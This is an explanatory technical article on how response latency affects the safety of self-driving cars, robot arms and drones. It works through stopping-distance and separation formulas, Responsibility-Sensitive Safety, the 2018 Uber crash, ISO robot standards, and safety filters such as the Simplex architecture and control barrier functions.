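# Safety of robots, drones and self-driving vehicles when events move faster than the system can assess them

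## Response time, stopping distance and levels of automation

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a car, a robot arm or a drone. These machines need time to turn sensor readings into movement, and their surroundings keep changing in the meantime. This delay is usually harmless, but it becomes a safety problem when people or breakable things are nearby and the scene changes faster than the machine can assess it. Engineers disagree about the right response, and much of the disagreement depends on a few quantities that are easiest to see in a car.

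### From the sensor to the brakes

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling down a city street at 50 km/h when a child steps out from behind a parked car 20 m ahead. The car's cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) first have to record the child, and recognition software has to identify the child in the data as a pedestrian. Prediction software then estimates where the child will be over the next few seconds, and planning software computes a new path and speed. Finally, the brakes and steering carry out the plan, a step called actuation. The car is still travelling at 50 km/h when it begins to brake.

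Sensors sample at fixed intervals, which limits the delay they add. A camera that takes 30 frames a second can miss a new hazard for at most 33 ms, and a lidar that scans ten times a second for at most 100 ms. Computing time varies more. Liu, Wang and Zhao (2023), in *COLA*, analysed the timing of Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. They defined reaction time as the sum of the wait for the next sensor frame, the computing time of every module, and the time data spend queueing while the computer is busy with earlier work. Computing and queueing times both grow with load. Heavy traffic lengthened prediction by a factor of about 1.5 and planning by about 1.8 because both modules had more obstacles to process, so the system reacts most slowly on busy streets, where it has the least time to react.

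The neural networks at the core of recognition do the same calculations whatever the image shows. Liu and colleagues found that the networks' timing was fairly stable, while the processing steps around them varied more. *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving* (2022) seems to conflict with this, as it found that computing times varied much more for perception than for planning. But that study ran its algorithms on the same input each time, so it measured variation caused by the computer and not by traffic.

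Recognition also adds a delay that measurements of computing time don't include. To avoid braking for objects that aren't there, the software typically starts tracking a new object only after detecting it in several recent frames. At ten scans a second, requiring three detections delays tracking until 200 ms after the first.

Carmakers can design part of the chain to make its timing more regular. Saito, Hagura and colleagues (2026), in *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs*, describe a computer that Sony Honda Mobility built for production cars, in which each step on the main path has to finish within a 100 ms cycle. The path from camera shutter to planner output takes 296 ms on average, against a budget of 350 ms. In an earlier version, the step that merges the sensor results waited on a fixed clock, and one late input could add a whole extra cycle.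 The 296 ms excludes sensor capture and motion control, which have their own budgets.

### Stopping distance

The distance a car needs in order to stop is

d = v·t + v²/(2b)

Here d is the distance in metres from the point where the car's sensors could first detect the hazard to the point where the car stops, and v is the car's speed in metres per second. The response time t runs from the moment an event can be sensed to the moment the machine starts to change its motion, and b is the deceleration under braking in metres per second squared. The car travels v·t before it starts to slow, and its braking distance is v²/(2b). Doubling the speed doubles the first distance and quadruples the second.

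At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), a car braking firmly at 7 m/s² needs about 14 m to stop, however good its computer is. A response time of 0.5 s adds 7 m, for a total of about 21 m, while 1.5 s adds 21 m, for a total of about 35 m. With the child 20 m ahead, the car that responds in 0.5 s has 13 m left for braking and hits the child at about 11 km/h. The car that responds in 1.5 s covers the whole 20 m before its brakes engage and hits the child at 50 km/h. Both response times are plausible. Half a second is roughly the Sony Honda figure plus some allowance for sensor capture and braking, and 1.5 s is the top of the range that Liu and colleagues quote for human drivers (700 to 1,500 ms).

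Engineers often express the same gap as time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which that distance is closing. For the child it is 20 / 13.9, or 1.4 s. Dividing the stopping formula by v shows that the car can stop in time only if the time to collision is at least t + v/(2b). At 50 km/h the braking part, v/(2b), is 1.0 s. That leaves a little over 0.4 s for everything from sensing to actuation, so even the quicker car does not quite stop in time.

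How much delay a car can tolerate depends on the situation. Liu and colleagues measured this limit in a driving simulator by delaying the control command slightly longer on each run until the car crashed.

| Situation | Speed | Distance | Longest delay without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes suddenly | 20 km/h | 10.0 m | 622 ms |
| Vehicle ahead brakes suddenly | 35 km/h | 10.0 m | 411 ms |
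| Vehicle cuts in closely | 25 km/h | 4.7 m | 236 ms |
| Pedestrian emerges from behind parked vehicles | 25 km/h | 3.9 m | 160 ms |

Unmodified Apollo had an average latency of 74 ms and a worst-case latency of 203 ms. At the average latency, the vehicle stops with room to spare in every row of the table, but at the worst-case latency it hits the pedestrian. Average latency is therefore a poor guide to safety.

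Delay also tends to have little visible effect until the safety margin runs out. In driving tests with added delay, *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that cars completed at least 92% of their routes with up to 100 ms of delay. Performance began to drop at around 150 ms, and at 200 ms the cars completed at most 8% of their routes and collided on at least 83%. The 150 ms threshold is specific to the models and routes tested, since Sony Honda designed a production system to work with twice that delay. Other systems are still likely to show a sudden drop, because delay causes failures once a car no longer has enough room to respond.

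### Response time, inference latency and action age

Response time is easily confused with two narrower quantities, inference latency and action age. Inference latency is the part of the response time that the AI model spends computing. *SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports inference latencies of 340 to 790 ms per decision for the stronger driving models that learn from video to predict how a scene will unfold. A car at 50 km/h travels 5 to 11 m in that time. Action age is the time from an observation to the execution of the action computed from it.

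Inference latency, action age and response time can differ within the same robot arm. In *When Delay Meets Drift*, Liu and Thapa Magar (2026) studied π0.5, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which is a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. In their set-up, the model outputs a batch of 50 short movements, the arm executes 20 of them a second, and the model starts on a new batch every half second. Computing a batch takes 221 ms on a consumer graphics card, which is the inference latency. Because the arm works through each batch for half a second, each movement is based on an image that is between 0.2 and 0.7 s old, which is its action age. If a cup tips over just after the camera has taken an image, the next image comes half a second later and computing adds another 0.2 s, so the response time is about 0.7 s, more than three times the inference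 latency.

Comparisons between machine and human reaction times often leave out part of the machine's delay. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) compares the 277 ms latency of an autonomous race car's software with the 600 to 700 ms that ordinary drivers typically need and the roughly 330 ms that elite racing drivers take to press a button. The paper concludes that the software is clearly quicker, but grants that a direct comparison is difficult. The comparison is harder still because, as Liu and colleagues point out, end-to-end latency of this kind usually leaves out the wait for the next sensor frame and assumes that the software recognises a change as soon as the data arrive.

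### Three ways of being too slow

A machine can detect a hazard late, detect it in time but misinterpret it, or interpret it correctly but act late. A child hidden behind a parked car is a case of late detection, and a faster computer would not help because the sensors cannot reach the child.

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The car's software had misinterpreted what it detected, and the car acted too late. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the radar detected her 5.6 s before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) and was more than 100 m away. Braking at 7 m/s² from that speed takes about 28 m, so the car detected her early enough to stop. But the software labelled her by turns as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded the record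 of her earlier positions each time the label changed. Without that record, it predicted that she would stay where she was or move along the neighbouring lane. It placed her fully in the car's path only 1.2 s before impact.

The system then acted late because Uber had programmed it to suppress emergency braking for one second. The delay was meant to guard against false alarms by giving the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. Uber had also capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³, so full braking took 1.4 s to reach. The car was still doing 39 mph (63 km/h) when it hit her. The software had misinterpreted its sensor data for more than four seconds, and the deliberate pause added another second. A faster processor would have changed little, because the software was receiving fresh sensor data throughout.

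The same sorting works for robot arm failures. *Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The estimate of the cup's position may be out of date, the grasp may be unsuitable, or the movement may come late. The outcome looks the same in each case, so engineers need evidence from the separate components to identify the cause.

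Delay and poor perception can also make each other worse. Liu and Thapa Magar ran the robot model π0.5 through 4,000 simulated episodes and counted a safety violation whenever the arm knocked an uninvolved object more than 2 cm or pressed too hard on something. With the camera in the position used in training, a 400 ms delay raised the violation rate from 4.5% to 8%. With the camera rotated by 60°, which makes the scene harder to interpret, the same delay raised it from 21.5% to 58.5%. They attribute this to poor perception and delay using up the same safety margin, with harm beginning once it is gone. The study tested only one model in simulation, but its results are a good reason to distrust latency tests that use only easy scenes.

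### Levels of automation

In a car, response time also depends on who has to respond. SAE International's engineering standard *J3016* (2021) sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, three of which matter here.

At level 2, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road and deals with whatever the system misses. From level 3 upwards, an automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving within set conditions. Level 3 still relies on a fallback user, who need not watch the road but must respond to a takeover request, the signal to resume driving. SAE International compares this to hearing a fire alarm, which people can do without monitoring it. A level 4 system needs no fallback user because it can bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition (a stable state, usually a stop) by itself.

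The levels of automation describe the role that the design assigns to a person, whether or not the person performs it. They apply to a feature, not to a whole car, so one car can offer level 2 on one road and level 3 on another. Automatic emergency braking does not count as driving automation because it acts only for a moment.

At levels 2 and 3, a human's reaction time can therefore become part of the response time t. The Uber car also relied on its operator as the main safeguard in an emergency. She was looking down at her phone until about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 s before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors.

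### When the machine is not a car

A car that has stopped stays put without further effort, so stopping is a natural fallback. Stopping is less simple for other machines. A robot arm can lock its joints, but it keeps hold of whatever is in its gripper and may keep pressing on a trapped hand. A two-legged robot stays upright through constant small corrections and falls if its motors cut out. A four-legged robot is steadier and can lower itself to the ground if it has a moment to do so. A drone with rotors can stop by hovering, which drains the battery, or by landing on whatever is below. A fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay in the air. For these machines, a safe stop is a manoeuvre that needs working sensors, power and time.

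### Five answers

Engineers have five main answers to the problem, and many machines combine several of them.

- The machine can keep its speed low and its distance large, so that a surprise leaves room even for a slow response.
- A safety filter, which is a simple and fast controller, can check the AI's commands and replace those that could lead to harm.
- Developers can make the AI itself respond faster, by cutting inference latency and action age.
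- The machine can pause or stop when its software signals that it may have misjudged the scene.
- The machine can hand control, or a single decision, to a person on board or at a distance.

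## Keeping speed low and distance large enough for surprises

Machines will sometimes be slow to assess a scene, and leaving room in advance allows for that. Engineers who favour this approach hold that a machine should never be where a foreseeable surprise leaves it no safe response. If it needs longer to assess a scene, it has to move more slowly or keep further away.

Roboticists use the term "inevitable collision state" for a state in which every manoeuvre still open to the machine ends in a collision. A car can enter one while its computer is still working out how to respond. In the earlier example of the child 20 m ahead, the car must start braking within a little over 0.4 s. After that, if it has no room to steer around her, it cannot avoid hitting her. A safe plan therefore has to subtract the response time from the time available.

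Solving the stopping formula for speed gives the highest speed at which a car can stop within the distance d that it can see to be clear:

v_max = b·(√(t² + 2d/b) − t)

With firm braking at 7 m/s², the limits are as follows.

| Clear distance ahead | Speed limit at 0.5 s response time | Speed limit at 1.5 s response time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 20 km/h | 11 km/h |
| 10 m | 32 km/h | 19 km/h |
| 20 m | 49 km/h | 33 km/h |

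When the sensors can see only a short distance ahead, a slow response uses up a larger share of that distance. The case for low speed is strongest for hazards hidden from the sensors, such as a child behind a parked van, because a car already driving at 20 km/h has most of the room it needs to stop when she appears.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known version of this idea for cars comes from Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. Absolute safety is impractical because a car with traffic on all sides cannot escape if a neighbour swerves into it, and a car that had to avoid ever being in that position could not leave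 the parking lot. RSS therefore requires only that the car never cause a collision and that it compensate for reasonable mistakes by others.

The model has five rules. A car must not hit the car in front, must not cut in recklessly, must not insist on its right of way, must take care where visibility is limited, and must avoid any crash that it can avoid without causing another. The first rule gives a minimum following distance:

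d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_own) − v_f²/(2·b_lead)

- v_r·ρ is the distance that the rear car covers at its current speed v_r during its response time ρ (the t of the stopping formula).
- ½·a·ρ² is the extra distance if the rear car happens to be accelerating during that time, at up to a.
- (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_own) is its braking distance from the higher speed it has then reached. Here b_own is the weakest braking that the car commits itself to, not the strongest it can manage.
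- v_f²/(2·b_lead) is the distance in which the front car, travelling at v_f, can stop if it brakes as hard as anyone may reasonably expect. The formula subtracts this distance because the front car keeps moving forward while it brakes.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² during its response time and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the lead car brakes at 8 m/s². With a response time of 0.5 s, the minimum distance is 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 m. With a response time of 1 s, it is 20 + 1.5 + 66.1 − 25 ≈ 63 m. The extra half second adds almost 20 m, about twice what the car would cover in that time at a steady speed, because the formula assumes the car speeds up throughout the delay and then has to brake from a higher speed.

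At response times around 0.5 s, each additional 100 ms adds nearly 4 m to the required distance. This matters when some of the computing is moved off the vehicle, because the response time then has to include the trip over the network and back. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the model to this case.

When the gap becomes too small, RSS lets the car continue as before during the response time, as long as it accelerates no harder than a. After that, the car must brake at b_own or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always does this never runs into the car in front, provided that the car in front brakes no harder than b_lead and doesn't reverse. The car can do the calculation separately for each neighbour and obey the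 strictest result, so the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of neighbours.

### Hidden areas and reasonable assumptions

The fourth rule covers places that the car cannot see into. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require the car to plan for hidden road users moving at any speed up to a reasonable limit, which may depend on the location and on who has right of way. At a blind junction, the car must creep forward slowly enough to be safe against anyone who keeps to that limit. They reject a stricter version, in which the car assumes that every hidden spot contains something moving at the worst possible speed, because a car waiting beside a building could then never join the main road. An unseen vehicle could always be moving fast enough to hit it.

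They are more permissive about pedestrians. They list a child behind a parked car as an example of a hidden hazard, but they let the car assume that a hidden pedestrian will not jump into the road. With such assumptions, they write, a car does not have to slow down much as it passes a parked bus. Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety*, the company's own summary of the rules, is more cautious. It gives the example of a crowded school drop-off zone, where drivers take extra care because children are unpredictable. The formulas allow either behaviour, depending on the numbers someone enters for each place. That choice became a practical matter in January 2026, when a driverless Waymo car collided with a child near a school in Santa Monica.

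Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such numbers, because these numbers determine what every driver, human or robotic, may expect of others. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model for automated driving has to make about other road users, such as how fast they may be going and how hard they may brake or accelerate, but does not set the values. In China, according to Mobileye, an industry alliance for intelligent transport approved a standard based on RSS in 2019.

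### Robot arms: speed-and-separation monitoring

Factories apply the same reasoning to robot arms through speed-and-separation monitoring. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a typical cell, in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The arm runs at full speed while both fields are empty. It slows in proportion to a person's advance through the warning field and stops when the person reaches the protective field.

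The size of the protective field comes from a formula in ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), a technical specification usually cited as ISO/TS 15066. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) writes it out as

S = v_h·(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + v_r²/(2a) + C + Z_d + Z_r

S is the smallest allowed distance between the person and the robot. The person approaches at speed v_h during both the system's reaction time T_r and the arm's stopping time T_s. The arm approaches at speed v_r during the reaction time, then travels another v_r²/(2a) as it stops at deceleration a. C is how far a hand or body can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it, and Z_d and Z_r cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

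When a person walks toward a robot arm at 1.6 m/s and the arm moves toward them at 1 m/s, the gap closes at 2.6 m/s. Every 100 ms of reaction time adds 0.26 m to the required separation, which is about 14% of the total in the worked example in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*. If an AI model takes 0.4 s longer to compute, the separation must grow by about 1 m, from just under 2 m to nearly 3 m, on every side from which a person can approach. Many factory floors don't have that space.

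The extra metre applies only if the AI model is part of the chain that detects people. A laser scanner wired directly to the stop circuit adds no AI inference latency to the formula, but a camera system that uses a neural network to find people does. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods...*, built such a camera system and measured its delay with a light bulb. The robot's controller switched the bulb on, and they measured the time until the arm had slowed to its safe speed. The longest delays came when the bulb lit up just after the camera had taken an image, because the system then had to repeat most of its processing. Bricher and Müller point out that functional-safety standards require the formula to use this worst-case delay rather than the average.

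The formula also needs a value for the person's speed. According to Bricher and Müller, a system that cannot measure this speed must use 1.6 m/s, or 2.0 m/s once the person is within half a metre. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) used 0.8 m/s instead because the workspace was small. With its other values (an arm speed of 0.3 m/s, a reaction time of 0.08 s and a stopping time of 0.15 s), the required distance is roughly 0.35 m. Using 1.6 m/s would raise it to more than 0.5 m.

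Walking robots are harder to fit into the formula. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies a related distance rule to a light curtain (a row of beams that detects anyone crossing it) placed in front of a humanoid robot. The robot's stopping time depends on its balance software and where it is in its stride, so the engineers could only put an upper bound on the distance, based on the slowest stop they measured. The robot may also be walking towards the curtain, which adds its speed to the person's.

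The legal weight of these distances has recently changed. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, did not address people and robots sharing a workspace (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, 2026). ISO/TS 15066 filled the gap in 2016, but as a technical specification, which ranks below a full standard. The second part of the new ISO 10218, published in February 2025, takes over its content. The British edition, BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), lists the separation distance in a normative annex, so a robot cell that uses this method must meet it to comply. European countries must withdraw conflicting national standards by March 2027. ISO/TS 15066 is still in print but has been due for revision since June 2025, and the title of its planned successor mentions only thresholds for physical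 contact.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) covers industrial robots and excludes consumer products, service robots in places open to the public, and the hazards of mounting a robot arm on a mobile platform. This separation rule therefore does not apply to household robots, which are among the machines most likely to encounter people with no safety training.

### Drones: speed limits from range and delay

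A drone flying fast through clutter often has no room to stop and has to dodge. Falanga and colleagues (2019), in *How Fast Is Too Fast?*, worked out how fast it can fly and still do so. They considered a drone that keeps its forward speed and moves sideways around a fixed obstacle. Its top safe speed is

v_max = R / (t + 2·√(r/a))

Here R is the distance at which the sensors detect the obstacle, t is the delay before the drone starts to move aside, r is how far aside it has to move, and a is its sideways acceleration. The term 2·√(r/a) is the time the drone needs to accelerate sideways and come to rest.

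Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, apply the formula to a drone that detects obstacles at 2 m, has to move 0.8 m aside and accelerates at 10 m/s². The dodge takes 0.57 s. An ordinary camera with a delay of 26 ms allows a safe speed of 3.38 m/s. An event camera, whose pixels each report changes in brightness as they happen, has a delay of 7 ms and allows 3.49 m/s. The shorter delay raises the safe speed by only 3%, while extending the detection range to 8 m quadruples it. They conclude that range, agility and good estimates of the obstacle's speed matter more than the sensor's latency.

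That conclusion holds for delays of a few hundredths of a second. If the same drone relied on a large model that took half a second to respond, its speed limit would fall from about 3.4 to 1.9 m/s. The limit for a more agile drone, capable of 50 m/s² of sideways acceleration, would fall from 7.5 to 2.7 m/s, losing most of the benefit of stronger motors.

Later studies have added to the formula. *How Fast Is Too Fast?* assumes the drone can accelerate sideways immediately, but a quadrotor has to tilt first, and *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) includes the time this takes. *Localization matters too* (2024) adds the drone's uncertainty about its own position. Mandaokar and Rinner extend the analysis to moving obstacles, whose speed must be subtracted from the drone's speed limit. They also include the time between first detecting an object and deciding to dodge, which in their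 system was a median of 61 ms, compared with 14 ms to process a radar frame and 330 ms for the dodge itself.

They use these times to calculate a critical distance, inside which the drone can no longer be sure of avoiding a collision. This distance resembles the edge of an inevitable collision state but is more cautious, because a drone that reacts too late may still escape by luck. At the highest closing speed in their flights, 14.6 m/s, reacting and dodging together took about 6 m. They set the drone to start its dodge 1.5 s before a predicted collision, several times earlier than necessary, and it avoided the ball in all 20 tethered indoor flights and all 39 free outdoor manoeuvres. Starting early had little downside with an obstacle as simple as a thrown ball, but it would cause many needless dodges in a crowded space.

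### How far the guarantee reaches

Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* states that a car which follows RSS will never cause an accident, and predicts that such cars would be responsible for accidents at a thousandth of the human rate. The mathematics behind the following-distance rule is sound. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised RSS in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, and proved that cars obeying the model do not collide lengthwise. But the proof holds only under the model's assumptions, and real traffic departs from them in several ways.

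The chosen numbers can be wrong. If the rear car in the worked example assumed that the lead car brakes at no more than 6 m/s², it would follow at 35 m instead of 43 m. If the lead car then braked at 8 m/s², the rear car could hit it at about 29 km/h while obeying every rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a following car cannot know how well the car ahead can brake. Setting b_lead very high removes the risk, but the car must then treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and no motorway could accommodate the resulting gaps.

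Response times vary too. Liu and colleagues found that Apollo's latency rose in heavy traffic, so a value of ρ based on its average latency would be too low when the road is busiest. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which a lead vehicle braked and reports average driver response times between 0.5 and 1.5 s. The set-up of the scenario, above all the time gap to the lead vehicle, explained 88% of the variation between studies. Drivers tend to respond later when they have more room, which makes the variation less dangerous than it looks, but no single number describes how quickly other drivers will respond.

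The model's definition of success is harder to defend, because RSS assigns responsibility for a collision, which is different from preventing it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian who waits at a red light and then steps out too close for an approaching car to stop. They write that the car is not responsible and so may drive at normal speed without allowing for the pedestrian. In another of their cases, a car is following a second car on a motorway when the second car swerves at the last moment, revealing a stationary vehicle. A car at 30 m/s that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 45 m to stop, and drivers commonly follow more closely than that. Under RSS, the car may assume that the driver ahead would never get so close to a stationary vehicle. If that assumption fails, there may be a crash for which neither vehicle in the crash is responsible.

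These surprises are foreseeable, yet RSS allows a car to drive into situations where they leave it no safe response. RSS therefore compromises on the position that opened this section. The compromise may well be reasonable, since human drivers make the same one, but "never causes an accident" is a much weaker guarantee than "never hits anyone it could have avoided by going slower".

Every margin also depends on perception. In the Tempe crash, a distance rule that relied on Uber's software would probably not have braked any earlier, because the software recognised too late that the woman was in the car's path. The separation formula for robot arms includes terms for position error, Z_d and Z_r, but these allow for a sensor misplacing a person by a few centimetres, not for the system failing to recognise her. Low speed protects better against such failures than a calculated distance does, because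 it gives the system more time to correct itself and makes any impact milder.

### What large margins cost, and attempts to shrink them

On roads, larger gaps reduce traffic flow. If every car at 20 m/s kept the 43 m gap of the worked example, a lane could carry about 1,500 vehicles an hour, and with the 63 m gap about 1,070. A busy motorway lane carries around 2,000. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that overly defensive cars would also confuse human drivers and block traffic.

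Part of the gap comes from caution about braking rather than from delay. If the car in the example could count on braking at 7 m/s² instead of 4, the minimum distance at a 0.5 s response time would fall from 43 m to 18 m. With braking at 4 m/s², even an instant response would only reduce it to 25 m. *ScenePilot* (2026) notes that RSS can overestimate the distance needed to avoid a crash, because it assumes weak braking and a full response time during which the car may accelerate. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a following-distance rule with milder assumptions, based on values linked to UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. It has a response time of 0.75 s, own braking of 4 m/s², lead-car braking of 7 m/s² and a 2 m buffer, with no allowance for acceleration. At 20 m/s it gives 38 m, compared with 53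 m for RSS with the same response time and the earlier values.

Several groups are trying to make margins large only when they need to be. *VLM-CASE* (2026) adds a term to the RSS distance that grows with speed and with poor visibility:

extra distance = (d₀ + τ·v)·(1 − o)^α

The visibility score o runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect visibility and adds no extra distance. The constants d₀ and τ set the size of the full margin, and α is at most 1. With α at 0.5, a drop in the score from 1 to 0.9 adds about a third of the full margin, so the car starts to leave more room at the first sign of fog. The method also assumes the car brakes less strongly on slippery roads.

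A factory robot arm needs less clear space around it when it moves slowly. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) surrounded each link of an arm with a virtual sphere and recalculated its radius every 0.1 s, so the stop zone grew and shrank with the arm's speed. Production took 11% longer than with no safety stops, but less time than with a conventional scheme that adjusts speed by distance. Bricher and Müller's camera system distinguishes people from other objects and, where a simpler system would stop the arm, slows it to a speed at which contact would stay within permitted force limits. In a screwdriving task, this shortened the work cycle by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. They call it a feasibility study with few participants, and the system has no safety certificate.

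Other designs change how the safety margin is set. The usual speed limit for an arm assumes that the person keeps walking towards it at a constant speed. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) instead predicts the smallest distance between person and robot throughout the stopping movement, accounting for whether the person is speeding up or slowing down. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* tracks where workers stand over time and then proposes new zones for the cell.

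All of these savings come from replacing a worst-case assumption with a measurement or a prediction, so the safety margin is only as reliable as that measurement or prediction. An assumed walking speed of 1.6 m/s wastes space when a worker is standing still, but glare on a camera lens doesn't affect it. Glare can distort a visibility score, and if the software rates a foggy road as clear, the car won't keep the extra distance it needs in fog.

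## A fast, simple safety system that can override the AI

Leaving room for every surprise takes time and space. The second approach lets the AI work at normal speed but puts a safety filter between it and the motors. The filter runs many times faster than the AI, does a calculation simple enough for engineers to check, and can override any command the AI sends.

Timing is part of the argument for such a system. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that the software and graphics processors that run neural networks are designed to be fast on average, not to finish by a guaranteed time. A large model may handle a cluttered table better than any hand-written controller, but engineers cannot yet prove that its answer will be both right and on time. A short formula takes about the same number of steps every time, so engineers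 can work out its longest computing time in advance. Supporters of this approach therefore treat the AI as untrustworthy and design the rest of the machine to stay safe when the AI is wrong or late.

### The Simplex architecture

The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s so that engineers could try out new control software on running equipment. It has an advanced controller, a simple controller, and a monitor that selects which one drives the motors. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the simple controller does not have to match the advanced one. For example, a delivery robot's simple controller doesn't need to navigate to the customer if it can reliably stop the robot.

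1. Engineers write the simple controller and work out the states from which it can still bring the machine to safety. These states form the recoverable region.
2. The AI runs the machine by default.
3. Many times a second, the monitor checks whether the machine would still be in the recoverable region after one more cycle under the AI.
4. If it would not, or if the AI misses a deadline, the monitor gives control to the simple controller.
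5. Once the machine is well inside the region again, the monitor can return control to the AI.

The simple controller has to take over while it can still recover. Suppose a wheeled robot is heading for a wall at 2 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and needs 0.1 s to start braking. Braking takes 1 m and the delay adds 0.2 m. A monitor that checks every 10 ms can leave the AI in control until the wall is 1.22 m away. One that checks every 0.4 s, about as often as some large models produce a decision, has to take over at 2 m. A faster monitor therefore reacts sooner and interferes less with the AI.

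Working out the recoverable region is the hard part. Nesti and colleagues tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover. For the pendulum, they could calculate a region that was certain to be recoverable. The rover's surroundings were too varied to describe with equations, so they set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles. A more general method computes every state that the machine could soon reach, but this can take more computing power than a small onboard processor has. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes designs that check candidate manoeuvres while the machine is running and use a stored safe one if the check takes too long.

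### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Simplex takes control away from the AI altogether. A gentler kind of safety filter changes the AI's command only as much as safety requires, often by means of a control barrier function. This is a number h that the filter calculates from the state of the machine. It is positive while the machine is safe and zero at the edge of danger, so the states with h ≥ 0 make up the safe set. The filter accepts a command only if

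dh/dt ≥ −α·h

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h would change under the command, and α is a positive constant that engineers choose. The inequality allows h to fall quickly far from the edge of the safe set but not at all at the edge, so a machine that starts in the set and always obeys the inequality stays in it. When the AI's command breaks the inequality, the filter finds the closest command that satisfies it.

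Suppose a robot is moving straight towards a person who is standing still, and it has to stay at least 0.5 m away. If x is the gap between them, h is x − 0.5. The gap shrinks at the robot's speed u, so the inequality becomes

u ≤ α·(x − 0.5)

Suppose α is 2 per second and the AI keeps commanding 1 m/s. At a gap of 2 m, the limit is 3 m/s and the filter passes the command unchanged. Below 1 m, it lowers the speed, to 0.5 m/s at 0.75 m and 0.2 m/s at 0.6 m, and it would allow no further approach at 0.5 m. If the person were walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the limit would be 1.6 m/s lower at every gap. The robot would have to stand still at 1.3 m and back away at anything less. If a wall kept it from backing away, no command it could carry out would satisfy the inequality.

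Digital controllers work in steps, and *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives the matching rule that h may shrink by no more than a fixed fraction of its current value at each step. With an α of 2 and 20 steps a second, the robot can use up at most a tenth of the remaining distance per step, so it never uses up all of it.

### What a delay does to the filter

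The inequality assumes that the gap measurement is current. Suppose instead that the measurement is 0.4 s old. At 1 m/s, the robot is then 0.4 m closer to the person than the filter calculates. The filter should start slowing the robot at a gap of 1 m but does so at 0.6 m. The robot overshoots the 0.5 m limit and comes within about 0.35 m of the person before it backs away.

A lower α makes the filter more cautious and more tolerant of delay. In this example, the robot stays outside the limit only if the delay is below 1/(e·α), where e is about 2.72. For an α of 2, that is about 0.18 s. Setting α to 0.9 would allow for the 0.4 s delay, but the robot would have to start slowing at a measured gap of 1.6 m.

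The other remedy is to predict where the machine will be when a command takes effect. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) has the filter calculate this using the commands already on their way to the motors. This requires an accurate delay figure and motion model, so the method adds a margin for prediction errors. A robot can predict its own movement well but cannot predict that a person will start walking, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.64 m in 0.4 s.

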